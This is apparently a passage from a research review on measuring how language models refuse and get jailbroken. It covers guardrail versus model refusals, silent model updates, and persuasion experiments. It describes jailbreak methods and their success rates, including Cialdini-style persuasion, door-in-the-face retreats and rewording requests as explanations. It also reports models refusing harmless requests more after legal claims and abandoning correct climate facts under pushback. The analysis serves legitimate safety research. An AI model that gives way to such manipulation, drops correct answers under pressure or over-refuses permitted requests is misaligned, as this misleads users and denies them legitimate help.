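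Cleanly separating the guardrail's refusals from the model's also requires the guardrail to act before the model does. A filter that checks finished replies may block one in which the model had already refused, and the operator cannot tell without seeing the blocked text.

### Telling them apart from outside

An operator can check a log to see which part of the system refused a request, but outsiders have to infer it from traces such as error codes, response times and writing style. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hackett and Garraghan that used these traces to separate guardrail blocks from model refusals, with a score of 0.98 out of 1. Outsiders can therefore make the distinction, at least on the systems tested, though it took a research project to do so.

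Some providers label refusals in the responses they send through an API, the interface that developers' programs use to reach a model. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that when a safety classifier declines a request, the response has the stop reason "refusal" and usually a category such as "cyber" or "bio". Jordan used labels of this kind to sort refusals. Someone using a chat window generally sees only the text of the reply.

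The meaning of a label can also change. Anthropic's documentation from May 2026 listed the model's own refusals as ordinary text, separate from the classifier's "refusal" label. In June, Anthropic described both classifier blocks and the model's own refusals as carrying that label, with the category showing which classifier had acted. Wintermute and colleagues counted every such label as a provider block, which is correct under the May description but overcounts blocks under the June one. Their split between provider blocks and model refusals for Claude models therefore depends on which description was accurate when they ran the tests.

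The wording of a refusal is a weaker clue to its source, because a fixed phrase may come from a filter or from a model following its instructions. *Gandalf the Red* (2025) reports on defences meant to stop a model from revealing a password, and it identifies refusals by their opening words. Some of the stock sentences came from software, while the hidden instructions told the model to use another.

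Hidden instructions can make a refusal look like ignorance. *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (2026) describes an attack on systems that answer questions from retrieved documents and are instructed to reply "I don't know" when the information is insufficient. The researchers took 212 such replies and ran the requests again without that instruction. In 206 cases the system then refused explicitly, so the original "I don't know" had been a refusal in the wording given by the instruction.

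This is a good test, but it requires control of the instructions. Outsiders can at best compare two products built on the same model, and those products may differ in more than their instructions. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, point out that Microsoft's Azure service by default adds content filtering to OpenAI models that OpenAI's own API does not. If a request fails on Azure but succeeds on OpenAI's API, the filter is as plausible a cause as the instructions.

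### Incapacity mistaken for safety

Some systems in the MLCommons benchmark may have looked safer under attack only because they couldn't follow the disguised requests. A more capable successor might understand such a request and answer it.

In Wintermute and colleagues' tests, 509 of 5,136 runs broke down and produced no usable output. The team recorded them as not blocked, so they did not count as refusals. If the team had counted every run without a harmful result as safe, these runs would have raised the safety score.

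A lack of ability can also make a system look less safe. Another 46 tasks in their benchmark had a hazard hidden in attached data, such as a protein sequence, and a model had to analyse the data to find it. A model that missed the hazard would accept the task, but this would be weak evidence of whether it refuses dangers it recognises.

The reverse error is to mistake a refusal for inability. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) tested an Anthropic model released in June 2026. On a benchmark of 1,122 rare-disease cases, Fable 5 refused 99.4% and named the right disease first in 0.36%, against 21% to 28% for three other models. On questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, it scored 79.7% with refusals counted as wrong answers and 96.6% with refusals excluded.

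To check whether Fable 5 missed exam questions because they were hard, the team looked at how the other three models did on the same questions. Of the 258 questions Fable 5 missed, 215 were answered correctly by all three, so most of its misses were not on hard questions. The check was less decisive on a specialist benchmark, where only 13% of its misses were questions that all the others got right.

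A guardrail seems to have caused the refusals that Okonkwo and colleagues recorded, although they conclude that the main limit on Fable 5 is its "willingness to engage". In their logs, every refusal on the rare-disease benchmark was an empty reply with a refusal label, which they describe as a block before generation. On the specialist benchmark, 39 of the 305 refused replies contained substantial clinical reasoning, so in those cases the model was apparently engaging with the request when something stopped it partway.

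### Chance

To measure how much chance affects refusals, Jordan took the prompts outside the harmful set that each model had refused once and sent them to that model four more times. Depending on the model, between 1.9% and 15.0% of these prompts got a mix of refusals and answers, so most refusals were repeatable. The estimate is rough because the two judges disagreed most on borderline replies. A looser rule for handling their disagreements raised the share of prompts with mixed results to between 22% and 35%.

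Repeating a request can show whether the result varies by chance, but it reveals little about the other causes. A guardrail with a fixed threshold will give the same verdict every time, and so will a model that refuses with a probability close to one. Four tries will also usually miss an answer that the model gives only 5% of the time.

### A different model may have answered

Developers who use Anthropic's API can choose to have declined requests retried on another model. The response then includes the name of the model that answered. Anthropic also keeps a record of the switch for about an hour and can send later turns of that conversation straight to the replacement. In an attack spread over several messages, the final answer may therefore come from a model the tester didn't select, and a tester who saves only the text won't know this. Okonkwo and colleagues saved the model names and found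 no sign of a switch, since all 1,945 of their refused responses listed Fable 5.

A provider might also switch models without announcing it, to save money or by mistake. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes the problem of detecting this for an auditor who can only draw samples from the service. For a prompt $x$, the advertised model has a distribution of replies $P_{\text{spec}}(y \mid x)$, and the service has a distribution $P_{\text{actual}}(y \mid x)$. A useful test must rarely flag an honest provider, rarely miss a substitution, and keep working if the provider tries to evade it.

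The problem gets harder when a provider substitutes only some of the replies. If a fraction $\rho$ of requests goes to another model, the attack success rate that a tester observes is

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{observed}} = (1-\rho)\,\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{advertised}} + \rho\,\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{substitute}}$$

Suppose an attack succeeds 2% of the time on the advertised model and 42% of the time on a cheaper one. If one request in ten goes to the cheaper model, the observed rate is 6%, which makes the advertised model appear three times as vulnerable as it is.

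An auditor cannot tell from a single reply whether a provider is serving the model it advertises, as *API-TAIL* (2026) notes. Honest providers also differ from one another because they use different temperatures and default instructions. The paper's method relies on the fact that an honest provider's settings shift all its replies together, while a substitute model writes some replies that are improbable for the advertised model at any temperature. The evaluation used 143,955 responses from commercial services, including 26 honest services that served two open-weight models. The test requires the advertised model's probabilities, so it is hard to use on a closed model.

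### The same name on a different day

Even if one model answers every request today, the system may change by next month. Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change that materially affects a system's behaviour without public disclosure. The change may be in the weights, the hidden instructions, a safety classifier, or the rules that route requests between models.

An unchanged model name is poor evidence that the system is the same. DeepSeek put out ten successive releases under the name "deepseek-chat" in nineteen months, although attentive testers could have learned this from its release notes. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine providers and found none that lets outsiders verify that the current system is the one described in its safety evaluation. Dated version names help testers identify the weights, but they don't guarantee that the classifiers and hidden instructions have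 stayed the same.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for changes directly. They sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as offered by one provider) and recorded the logarithms of the probabilities for the most likely next tokens. These numbers fluctuate a little even when nothing has changed, so the team averaged them over 24 hours and compared each day with the next:

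$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Here $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the average log probabilities of token $i$ on the two days, and $m$ is the number of tokens. The team flagged a change only when $S$ was large and far above the endpoint's usual level. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, whose users might have expected them not to change.

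Chauvin and colleagues could not confirm the changes. Two providers replied that they could not share details, and two did not reply. The method also can't distinguish new weights from new hardware. It needs output probabilities, which is slightly more than black-box access, and only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on a large gateway supplied them. Some changes do become public. The paper mentions three incidents in 2025 in which altered hidden instructions reached users of xAI's Grok on the social network X.

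A second test may therefore examine a different system from the first. If an attack worked on 60 of 100 requests in March and 20 of 100 in June, the provider may have retrained the model, added a filter or rerouted the traffic. Jordan acknowledges that eight of the nine model names in the study were not tied to a fixed version, so anyone who repeats it will test whatever versions are in service at the time. Zhang and colleagues found that their results changed by up to 10 points between rounds of data collection.

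Testers can limit the problems caused by system changes by running the attacks in random order within one session, so that any change affects all of them alike, and by including the same control prompts each time. If the results for the control prompts also change, the attack probably isn't what changed. Even if those results stay the same, the system may have changed in a way that affects only the attack.

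### What "the model resisted" can mean

When a tester has examined only the system as a whole, "the model resisted" means only that, on certain dates, the service sold under this name did not give a harmful reply to these requests, according to this judge. That is often what a customer or regulator wants to know, but it doesn't show which component was responsible.

The rate of harmful replies depends on whether blocked requests are counted. *BioDisclose* (2026), a benchmark for biomedical safety, counts them as disclosing nothing in its main analysis and leaves them out in a second one. Suppose a provider blocks 20 of 100 requests and the model gives harmful replies to 20 of the other 80. The rate is 20% if the blocked requests count as safe and 25% if they are left out. The 20% figure describes the whole system, while the 25% figure describes the model only on requests that got past the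 filter, which may be easier or harder to refuse than the blocked ones.

For a guardrail followed by a model, the chance of a harmful reply is a product:

$$P(\text{harmful reply}) = P(\text{passes guardrail}) \times P(\text{model complies} \mid \text{passes guardrail})$$

An attack success rate of 5% could mean that the guardrail lets through one request in ten and the model complies with half of those. It could also mean that the guardrail lets everything through and the model complies with one request in twenty. Customers of the service would see the same rate either way, but a company that ran the same weights without the guardrail might see a rate close to 50% in the first case and 5% in the second.

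A harmful reply is easier to interpret than a refusal. It has passed every barrier in the system, so the guardrail failed to block it and whichever model answered complied. A refusal shows only that at least one barrier worked. If testers know which model answered, they can therefore usually say "the model complied" with more confidence than "the model resisted".

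## Which features of a request or conversation change the model's answer?

A tester who can't see whether a filter or the model refused a request can still find out which features of the input affected the result. The tester writes the inputs, so they can run a controlled experiment in which they change one feature, keep everything else the same, send both versions many times and compare the results.

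### Changing one feature at a time

To test whether claiming a profession makes a model more willing to answer, it is better to send every request both with and without the claim than to use a different set of requests for each condition, because one set may be harder than the other. Psychologists can rarely do this because people remember questions they have already heard. A model without a memory feature starts each conversation afresh, so the tester can send both versions of the same request hundreds of times.

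For request $i$, let $\bar p_i^{A}$ be the share of replies that comply with the plain version, and $\bar p_i^{B}$ the share that comply when the feature is present. The average per-item difference over $n$ requests is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\bar p_i^{B}-\bar p_i^{A}\right)$$

If the model answers a request in 3 of 10 tries without the feature and 6 of 10 with it, that request contributes 30 percentage points. A request contributes nothing if the model always answers it, with or without the feature.

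The average can hide large differences between requests. If a feature raises compliance by 40 points on half the requests and lowers it by 40 on the rest, $\Delta$ is zero. These differences also limit an experiment's precision, so adding requests is usually a better use of a budget than repeating the same ones. In a test of Claude Opus 5 with 60 requests, Jordan calculated that going from one try per version to ten narrowed the margin of error only from 12.9 to 8.6 points. With ten tries per version, going from 10 requests to 60 narrowed it from 19.4 to 8.7.

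If the system stays the same throughout and the judge makes the same errors on both versions, $\Delta$ measures how much the change in the input affects this model's compliance with these requests. This effect is causal, but $\Delta$ doesn't show how the change produces it. A claimed profession could produce the same $\Delta$ by making the request look legitimate to the model, moving its wording away from the refused examples in training, or getting it past a guardrail.

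It can also be unclear which feature the tester has changed, because the tester edits words but usually draws a conclusion about an idea, such as authority or urgency. *Silicon Formalism* (2026), an experiment on how language models decide legal cases, discusses the objection that a small edit may shift a model's unstated assumptions about the situation, so that the two versions differ in more than the intended way. One of its remedies is to tell the model that it is in an experiment. In a test of refusals, telling the model this could itself change the answer.

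### The Wharton persuasion study

In May 2026, PNAS published a large experiment of this kind, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026). It tested whether seven principles of persuasion that work on people also work on models. The principles come from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author of the study. In a preliminary study, *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), persuasion raised compliance by the older GPT-4o mini from 33.3% to 72.0% over 28,000 conversations.

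The 2026 study used three models that reason before they answer: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Every conversation asked how to make one of six regulated substances. The team chose substances that the models sometimes explained and sometimes refused, so that compliance could rise or fall. For each persuasion principle, they wrote two prompts of similar length, tone and context, only one of which used the principle. They ran 500 conversations for each combination of model, substance, principle and prompt, for a total of 126,000. Compliance rose from 35.3% with the control prompts to 51.3% with the persuasion prompts. Both rates count partial answers as compliance.

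| Principle | What the persuasive version adds or changes | Control (%) | Persuasion (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The model first answers an easier, related question | 47 | 83 | 36 |
| Unity | A relative asks instead of a stranger | 23 | 45 | 22 |
| Social proof | Other people commonly look into the same thing | 57 | 76 | 19 |
| Authority | A famous scientist asks instead of a stranger | 25 | 35 | 10 |
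| Scarcity | Time seems to be running out | 54 | 63 | 9 |
| Liking | The user praises the model | 19 | 26 | 7 |
| Reciprocity | The user has gone to more trouble for the model | 24 | 31 | 7 |

Compliance rose in all 21 pairings of a model with a principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant, which is good evidence that these additions matter. Meincke and colleagues warn against using the table to rank the principles, because the size of each effect depended heavily on how they worded the principle.

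In the control column, compliance ranged from 19% to 57% depending on the wording, even though all seven controls used the same models and substances. That spread is more than twice the average effect of persuasion.

The choice of control also complicates the results for single principles. In the example the team published, the control for commitment is the bare question, which had a compliance rate of 47%. If the other models and substances got the same wording, attributing the question to a stranger roughly halved compliance, to 23%, and attributing it to a relative instead only brought it back to 45%. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and one steroid, Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* reports compliance of 6% with the stranger and 66% with the relative. That gap could mean that mentioning a relative raises compliance, that mentioning a stranger lowers it, or both.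 The persuasive versions of authority, liking and reciprocity also had lower compliance rates than the bare question.

The matched controls are still the right comparison for testing whether a cue matters within a given scene. To learn whether a tactic makes a model less safe, researchers also need to compare against the bare question.

For commitment, the strongest principle, the control has one turn and the persuasive version has two, so the conversations differ in both length and content. In the persuasive version, the context already contains the model's answer to a similar chemistry question before the real request. The model may be keeping to a commitment, or it may be continuing a question-and-answer pattern with the earlier answer as a useful example.

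### The "parahuman" interpretation

Meincke and colleagues describe the models as "parahuman", meaning that they respond to social persuasion as people do. The researchers don't know exactly why persuasion works, but they think training is the most plausible cause. In human-written text, people defer to experts, return favours and treat relatives more leniently than strangers. A model that learns to continue such text may learn these patterns too, and human raters then reward it for polite and cooperative replies.

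Some of the researchers' observations fit this account. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan (2026), in an interview for *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, that a model was more likely to do something if told that a survey of people had recommended it, but that a survey of AIs had no effect. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) similarly reports that models moved further towards an answer attributed to human experts than towards one attributed to other models. Meincke and Shapiro also said that compliance plummets when a model detects a tactic, as it may with people, so for newer models they hid the time pressure in a list of dull technical details. The 16-point average therefore comes partly from cues that the team had made subtler to avoid detection, and cruder flattery or pressure might be less effective.

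The models refuse more directly than people, who usually soften a refusal with an excuse or a hedge. In the tests reported in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), 90% of the models' refusals were explicit, about 3% opened with an explanation, and none hedged.

Claiming authority can also make models refuse more often. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on harmless requests that look dangerous, with and without an opening line in which the user claimed to be a defence lawyer or legal counsel at a supreme court. Three of the models refused significantly more often with either claim, and rewording the claim made no significant difference. The fourth, Qwen 3, hardly refused anything. With paragraphs from real Swiss criminal judgments in English, the supreme-court line raised Llama 3.1's refusal rate from 18.8%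 to 69.0%. Two of the models refused more often after a polite legal introduction than after an explicit instruction to ignore content restrictions.

The effect also depended on language. Apertus, a Swiss model, refused 2% of the French requests about violence without the supreme-court line and 32% with it. In German, it refused 1% without the line and 2% with it.

These results don't directly contradict the Wharton study, because the requests were harmless, the models were smaller, and the authority was claimed by the user rather than held by a character in a scene. Kucherenko and colleagues suggest that the models were already close to refusing such requests and that the legal claim led them to refuse. But a rule that authority makes models comply would have wrongly predicted fewer refusals.

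### Asking for too much first

Jordan's main experiment, published in September 2026, tests the parahuman interpretation more carefully. It concerns the door-in-the-face technique, in which someone makes a large request, expecting a refusal, and then makes a smaller one. In the original 1975 field experiment, 50.0% of people agreed to the smaller request after refusing the larger one, compared with 16.7% of those asked directly.

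Jordan wrote 60 pairs of requests. Each small request asked the model to name, as its opinion, the worst member of some class of institutions, such as the airline with the worst safety culture. The large version asked it to rank every member of the class, declare the ranking objectively correct and insult anyone who disagreed. Nine models received each small request ten times under each of four conditions:

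- directly, with nothing before it;
- after a harmless factual question on the same topic;
- after the large version of a request on a different topic;
- after its own large version.

The table gives the rate for the direct request and the change in points under each other condition. The column for unrelated requests comes from a partly separate set of conversations and uses the direct requests in that set as its baseline.

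| Model | Direct request (%) | After a harmless question | After an unrelated large request | After its own large version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3 | −18.5 | +16.8 | +36.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | −6.2 | +10.7 | +25.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3 | −15.6 | −6.5 | +16.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7 | −3.7 | +0.3 | +13.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0 | −34.5 | −12.8 | +5.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2 | −10.5 | −11.8 | −2.2 |
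| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8 | −17.8 | −23.8 | −15.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | −29.5 | −30.5 | −16.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7 | −24.0 | −25.8 | −23.0 |

The technique raised compliance in four Anthropic models, lowered it in three models from three companies, and had no clear effect on the other two. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the direct requests about equally often, so different starting points don't explain why compliance rose 36.5 points for Opus 5 and fell 23.0 for Gemini. On 29 of the 60 requests, the same conversation plan raised Opus 5's compliance and lowered Gemini's, so the opposite results didn't come from the two models responding to different subsets of the requests.

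Asking a harmless question first tests whether any earlier exchange would have had the same effect. It lowered compliance on all nine models, so the gains on the Anthropic models can't come merely from having an earlier exchange. If Jordan had used this condition as the only baseline for the retreat, the conclusion would have changed on five of the nine models, and the technique would have seemed to work on some where it backfires.

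The unrelated large request tests whether any earlier refusal would do. Each of the 60 large requests opened ten conversations before its own small request and ten before small requests on other topics. The openings were therefore the same in both conditions, and only their relation to what followed differed. This makes it possible to split the effect in two:

$$\underbrace{p_{\text{own}}-p_{\text{direct}}}_{\text{whole effect}} = \underbrace{p_{\text{unrelated}}-p_{\text{direct}}}_{\text{an earlier refusal}} + \underbrace{p_{\text{own}}-p_{\text{unrelated}}}_{\text{the retreat itself}}$$

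In this set of conversations, an earlier refusal added 16.8 points on Opus 5 and the retreat added 21.5, for a total increase of 38.3. On Haiku 4.5, the retreat added 12.3 points but an earlier refusal subtracted 30.5, for a net decrease of 18.2. The retreat's estimated effect was positive on all nine models and statistically significant on seven. The models differ mainly in how they respond when they have just refused something.

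The harmless question was on the same topic and the unrelated request was not, so part of the effect attributed to an "earlier refusal" may come from changing the subject. Testing a harmless question on another topic would separate the two effects.

Opus 5 also didn't always refuse the large request. Of 15 replies that Jordan read, four gave the complete ranking, so naming one institution afterward gave away little more. When Jordan counted only conversations in which Opus 5 had refused, the gain was still between 27.0 and 33.7 points, depending on the weighting. That comparison is less reliable because it selects conversations by what the model did after the experiment began.

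The same words moved two models in opposite directions, and the parahuman interpretation gives no way to predict which model would do which. The inconsistency could still fit that interpretation, because people are inconsistent too. In humans, the retreat technique works mainly for good causes and can backfire when the first request is outrageous. Both studies tested the same version of GPT-5 mini. The commitment technique raised its rate of not refusing by 33.1 points, while the effect of the retreat technique could have been chance. Some human patterns do appear in some models, but each pattern has to be tested on each model.

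### Explanations instead of instructions

Jordan also tried the technique on requests from public benchmarks that each model had sometimes refused and sometimes answered. No model gained significantly. Opus 5 lost an estimated 13.3 points, but with only 30 requests the true effect could be anything from a loss of 33 to a gain of 7.

Jordan's explanation is that the two sets ask for different things. The 60 constructed requests ask only for a judgement, while most of the refused benchmark requests ask for something a person could use, such as instructions, code or a text to send. To test this explanation, Jordan had 265 requests for usable material rewritten as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The models answered 263 of the rewritten requests on all four tries.

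Some improvement would have occurred by chance, because the original requests had received mixed responses and a request that fails half the time will sometimes succeed four times in a row. Jordan calculated that about 29 of the 265 requests would have succeeded every time even if rewriting had made no difference.

The effect is therefore real, but the numbers make its cause look more certain than it is. The rewrites changed both the wording and what was requested, and as Jordan acknowledges, nobody has yet run the same test with rewrites that still ask for usable material. It is also debatable whether this counts as getting round a refusal, because a model that will explain how a fraud works but won't write the fraudulent letter is answering a different request.

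Jordan proposes that models tend to stay consistent with what they have just said. A model that declines to rank airlines because it has no objective basis can still offer an opinion without contradicting itself. But if it declines to write instructions because they would be harmful, the same reason applies to a request for shorter instructions. This could also explain the commitment result in the Wharton study, where the model had just answered a request instead of refusing one.

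The evidence for this hypothesis is indirect. Before the main run, Jordan predicted that Opus 5 would give way on requests it had refused for lack of knowledge and hold firm on those it considered wrong. The prediction went untested because raters unanimously put 53 of the 60 refusals in the first group and none in the second. The model complied more often after refusals that ended with an offer covering the smaller request, but the link disappeared once Jordan controlled for what the request asked for and whether the model had really refused the large one. A direct test would insert the same refusal into the conversation with and without such an offer, then compare the replies.

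### Features that work only together

Real attacks usually combine several features, such as a fictional setting, a claimed purpose and a required format. Testers can find out which features matter by removing each in turn and measuring how far the success rate falls, but the results can be misleading when features depend on one another.

In a hypothetical attack with two features, the model complies 10% of the time with neither feature, 15% with either one alone, and 50% with both. Removing either feature from the full attack lowers compliance by 35 points. The two drops add up to 70 points, although the full attack raises compliance by only 40. Adding either feature alone to the plain request raises compliance by 5 points, so the two increases account for only 10 of the 40.

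Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a shared payoff among players, settle the accounts by averaging over every order in which the features could arrive. If $N$ is the set of $n$ features and $v(S)$ is the success rate when only the features in $S$ are present, the credit for feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

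With two features there are only two orders. The first feature adds 5 points if it comes first and 35 if it comes second, so its credit is 20. The other feature also gets 20, and the total is now right. But very different attacks can earn the same credits:

| | Features need each other | Features add up | Features can replace each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Either one alone | 15% | 30% | 45% |
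| Both | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Shapley credit for each | 20 points | 20 points | 20 points |
| Interaction | +30 points | 0 | −30 points |

The interaction in the last row is what the pair adds beyond the sum of its separate effects:

$$I = v(\{1,2\})-v(\{1\})-v(\{2\})+v(\varnothing)$$

Here $v(\varnothing)$ is the success rate with neither feature. This row would matter to a developer because training the model to ignore one of the features would cut the success rate to 15% in the first case but only to 45% in the last. The equal credits of 20 points do not show this difference.

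Words often interact. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) gives the example of "green hand", which means a beginner only when both words are present. Its method hides every possible combination of words and measures the effect that each group has only when all its words are present. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a related method, the Shapley–Taylor index, which extends Shapley values to give credit to groups of features as well as single ones.

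Testing every combination of $n$ features means testing $2^n$ combinations, which is more than a million for twenty words. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) could test all 32 combinations of five components in the instructions for AI agents. It found 183 cases in which a component helped more when added to a larger set than to a smaller one, so picking components one by one was unreliable. The interference between components also reversed between a model with 8 billion weights and one with 70 billion. The study wasn't about refusals, but it suggests that a result from one model may not hold for another.

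Each combination also needs repeated tries. *llmSHAP* (2025) notes that saving a single reply per combination makes the credits add up neatly but can make the model look less random than it is. In the invented example, 100 tries in each of the four cells would give the 30-point interaction a margin of error of about 15 points, so an interaction of 10 points could easily go unnoticed.

Deleting words can also make a prompt ungrammatical or change the request. A tester studying only a few features can avoid this by writing a natural version of the prompt for each combination of them.

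### Do classifications of jailbreaks predict failures?

Researchers have also tried to explain jailbreaks by sorting them into categories. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) defines the two categories of the best-known scheme, which comes from a 2023 paper by Wei and colleagues. The first is competing objectives, where a model has learned to be both helpful and safe, and an attack strengthens its tendency to help, for example by stating an educational purpose. The second is mismatched generalisation, where the model's abilities extend further than its safety training, so it may understand a request in an unusual form but not refuse it.

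The scheme dates from models that companies have long since replaced, but researchers still use it. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) sorts attacks into the same two categories. The categories are useful names for things that can go wrong, but a weak guide to what will go wrong. If a legitimate purpose strengthens helpfulness, a lawyer's introduction should reduce refusals, but in three of the small open models it increased them. If safety training lags behind ability, encoded requests should succeed, but in the MLCommons benchmark they did only slightly better than plain requests. Someone who favours the scheme could say that safety training now covers encodings, but if the scheme fits either result, it can't predict which one will occur.

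The scheme can still lead to testable predictions. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* uses mismatched generalisation to predict that techniques a model resists separately may succeed in combination, because the combination is further from anything in its safety training. Testing a model with neither technique, each one alone and both together could refute this predicted positive interaction. A successful combined attack would be less conclusive, since it may also be longer or more confusing, which could explain its success.

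In a more recent paper, *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations*, Zhou, Sun and Meng sort 43 attacks into four types by the weakness they exploit: inputs unlike the training data, learned patterns of human behaviour, attention spread thinly over a long or distracting context, and the tendency to continue a reply in the way it began. They argue that these types help researchers anticipate new attacks and choose defences.

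Most of the 43 attacks fall under more than one type, however, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to determine how much each type contributes to an attack's success. Their statistics also describe how researchers build attacks and don't predict which models or requests will fail. For instance, they find that attacks which search for an effective human pattern tend to use repeated rounds of prompting.

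A predictive scheme would have to do better than a guess based on how each attack had performed on other models. Chang and colleagues found that which jailbreaks work on a model depends partly on chance in its training, so there is probably a limit to how well a scheme based only on the type of attack can predict the results.

### Testing a developer's own claims

Testers can start from what a developer says about its model instead of from a theory of attacks. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) did this in October 2026 with the system cards (the published safety reports) for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They found 56 claims in the sections on self-harm, violence and bias, 29 of which could be tested with prompts. Most of the others concerned internal behaviour or evaluations that an outsider can't reproduce.

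The team then looked for prompts that would test each claim. An existing benchmark had suitable prompts for only 17 of the 29 claims, so a high score would not show whether the other 12 were true. For nine of the 17, a harmful answer instead of a refusal would be evidence against the claim.

The team tested whether refusals held up under different wording by applying seven kinds of automatic change to 97 harmful prompts. A program could swap in synonyms, insert or delete a descriptive word, switch from first to third person or the reverse, paraphrase the whole request, or replace the group it mentioned with a similar one. It could also apply several changes in a row. After automatic checks on grammar and meaning, 1,836 variants remained. The two models had refused more than 95% of the original prompts. Using the majority vote of three automated judges, the team counted 312 cases in which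 a model refused the original and answered a variant.

Human reviewers confirmed 19 of the 312 apparent failures. Some of the rejected cases were errors by the judges, which also affect comparisons of attack success rates. In many others, the rewording had changed the request. In a sample of 150 variants, 134 kept the harmful intent of the original, but only 88 of the 312 apparent failures clearly kept it. The models were more likely to answer variants that had accidentally become harmless. A tester who checks only a random sample of variants can therefore conclude that they preserve the harmful intent, even though most of the apparent failures come from variants that don't clearly do so.

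The 19 confirmed cases came from 11 of the 167 model-prompt pairs in which the model had refused the original prompt. They involved five of the seven kinds of change, but 19 cases are too few to show which kind is most effective. The count may also understate the problem, because people reviewed only the cases that the automated judges had flagged. Chance probably played some part too. When the team sent the 312 variants again, about 80% of the replies still counted as answers, but a single refusal of an original prompt is weak evidence that the model would refuse it again.

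Moshood and colleagues report that these cases contradict six of the nine claims, but that number depends on how strictly one reads each claim. The claim that Opus 4.8 "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs" appears in the system card's discussion of a particular bias benchmark. The team counted a list of slurs as a counterexample, although the model had presented the list as possible material for education or content moderation. The three researchers agreed only moderately on which claims a failure to refuse would contradict.

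## Why does a model give way on some questions and hold firm on others?

The experiments so far kept the request the same and changed the attack. With factual questions, a tester can also raise the same objection to many answers and record which ones the model maintains.

UNESCO and University College London presented a large test of this kind at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the researchers challenged correct answers from fifteen models, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming expertise, and then by citing made-up evidence. Every model gave way, and some eventually agreed that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. Das reports in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points.

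About 80% of the answers that changed did so at the first sign of disagreement. Kitson (2026), in *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged*, gives the figure as eight out of ten systems, although all fifteen gave way. The figure is a share of the changed answers, not of all the right answers. The models answered about 90% of neutral questions correctly. If the pushback test started from a similar level, they abandoned 34% to 39% of their right answers in total, and roughly 30% at the first objection. Most right answers would then have survived every step, including the fabricated evidence.

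The later steps were tried only on answers the model had already kept after an objection. Those answers were probably harder to change, so the later steps aren't necessarily weaker than the first.

Researchers have proposed several reasons why some answers are sturdier than others.

| Possible predictor | Why it might protect an answer | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| A strong first answer | The next-best answer is far behind | Output probabilities, or how often repeated tries agree |
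| A common subject | The training text stated the fact many times | Counts in open training data |
| An implausible false claim | It conflicts with much of what the model learned | Try several false claims on one question |
| Good sources | A search can supply the right answer | Inspect or replace the search results |
| A widely written language | The model learned from more text in it | Ask the same question in several languages |
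| A settled question | Training text mostly agrees | Compare settled questions with disputed ones |

These predictors overlap a great deal. A question about an obscure village is likely to have a weak first answer, little training text and few good sources, so a test of any one predictor may pick up the effect of another.

### Measuring how far a text moves an answer

Counting changed answers misses a lot. A false statement might cut the probability of the right answer from 95% to 55%, and the model would still usually give it. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, proposed two scores that use the whole distribution of answers. The persuasion score $\psi$ measures how much a context $c$ (a text placed before the question) changes the probabilities of the answers $a$ to a question $q$. The susceptibility score $\chi$ is the average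 persuasion score over all the contexts in the test:

$$\psi(c,q)=\sum_a p(a\mid c,q)\,\log\frac{p(a\mid c,q)}{p(a\mid q)} \qquad\qquad \chi(q)=\sum_c p(c)\,\psi(c,q)$$

Suppose a test asks for the capital of Australia and uses two contexts equally often. After a text stating that it is Sydney, the model gives Canberra and Sydney a probability of 50% each. After a text stating that it is Canberra, the split is 90% to 10%. The baseline $p(a \mid q)$ is the average over the two contexts, 70% to 30%. The persuasion score of the false text is then

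$$0.5\,\ln\frac{0.5}{0.7}+0.5\,\ln\frac{0.5}{0.3}\approx 0.09$$

The same sum for the true text gives 0.12, so the question's susceptibility is about 0.10. For a question about an obscure village, the model might assign a 90% probability to whichever answer the text states. The baseline would then be 50% for each answer, both texts would score 0.37, and the question's susceptibility would also be 0.37.

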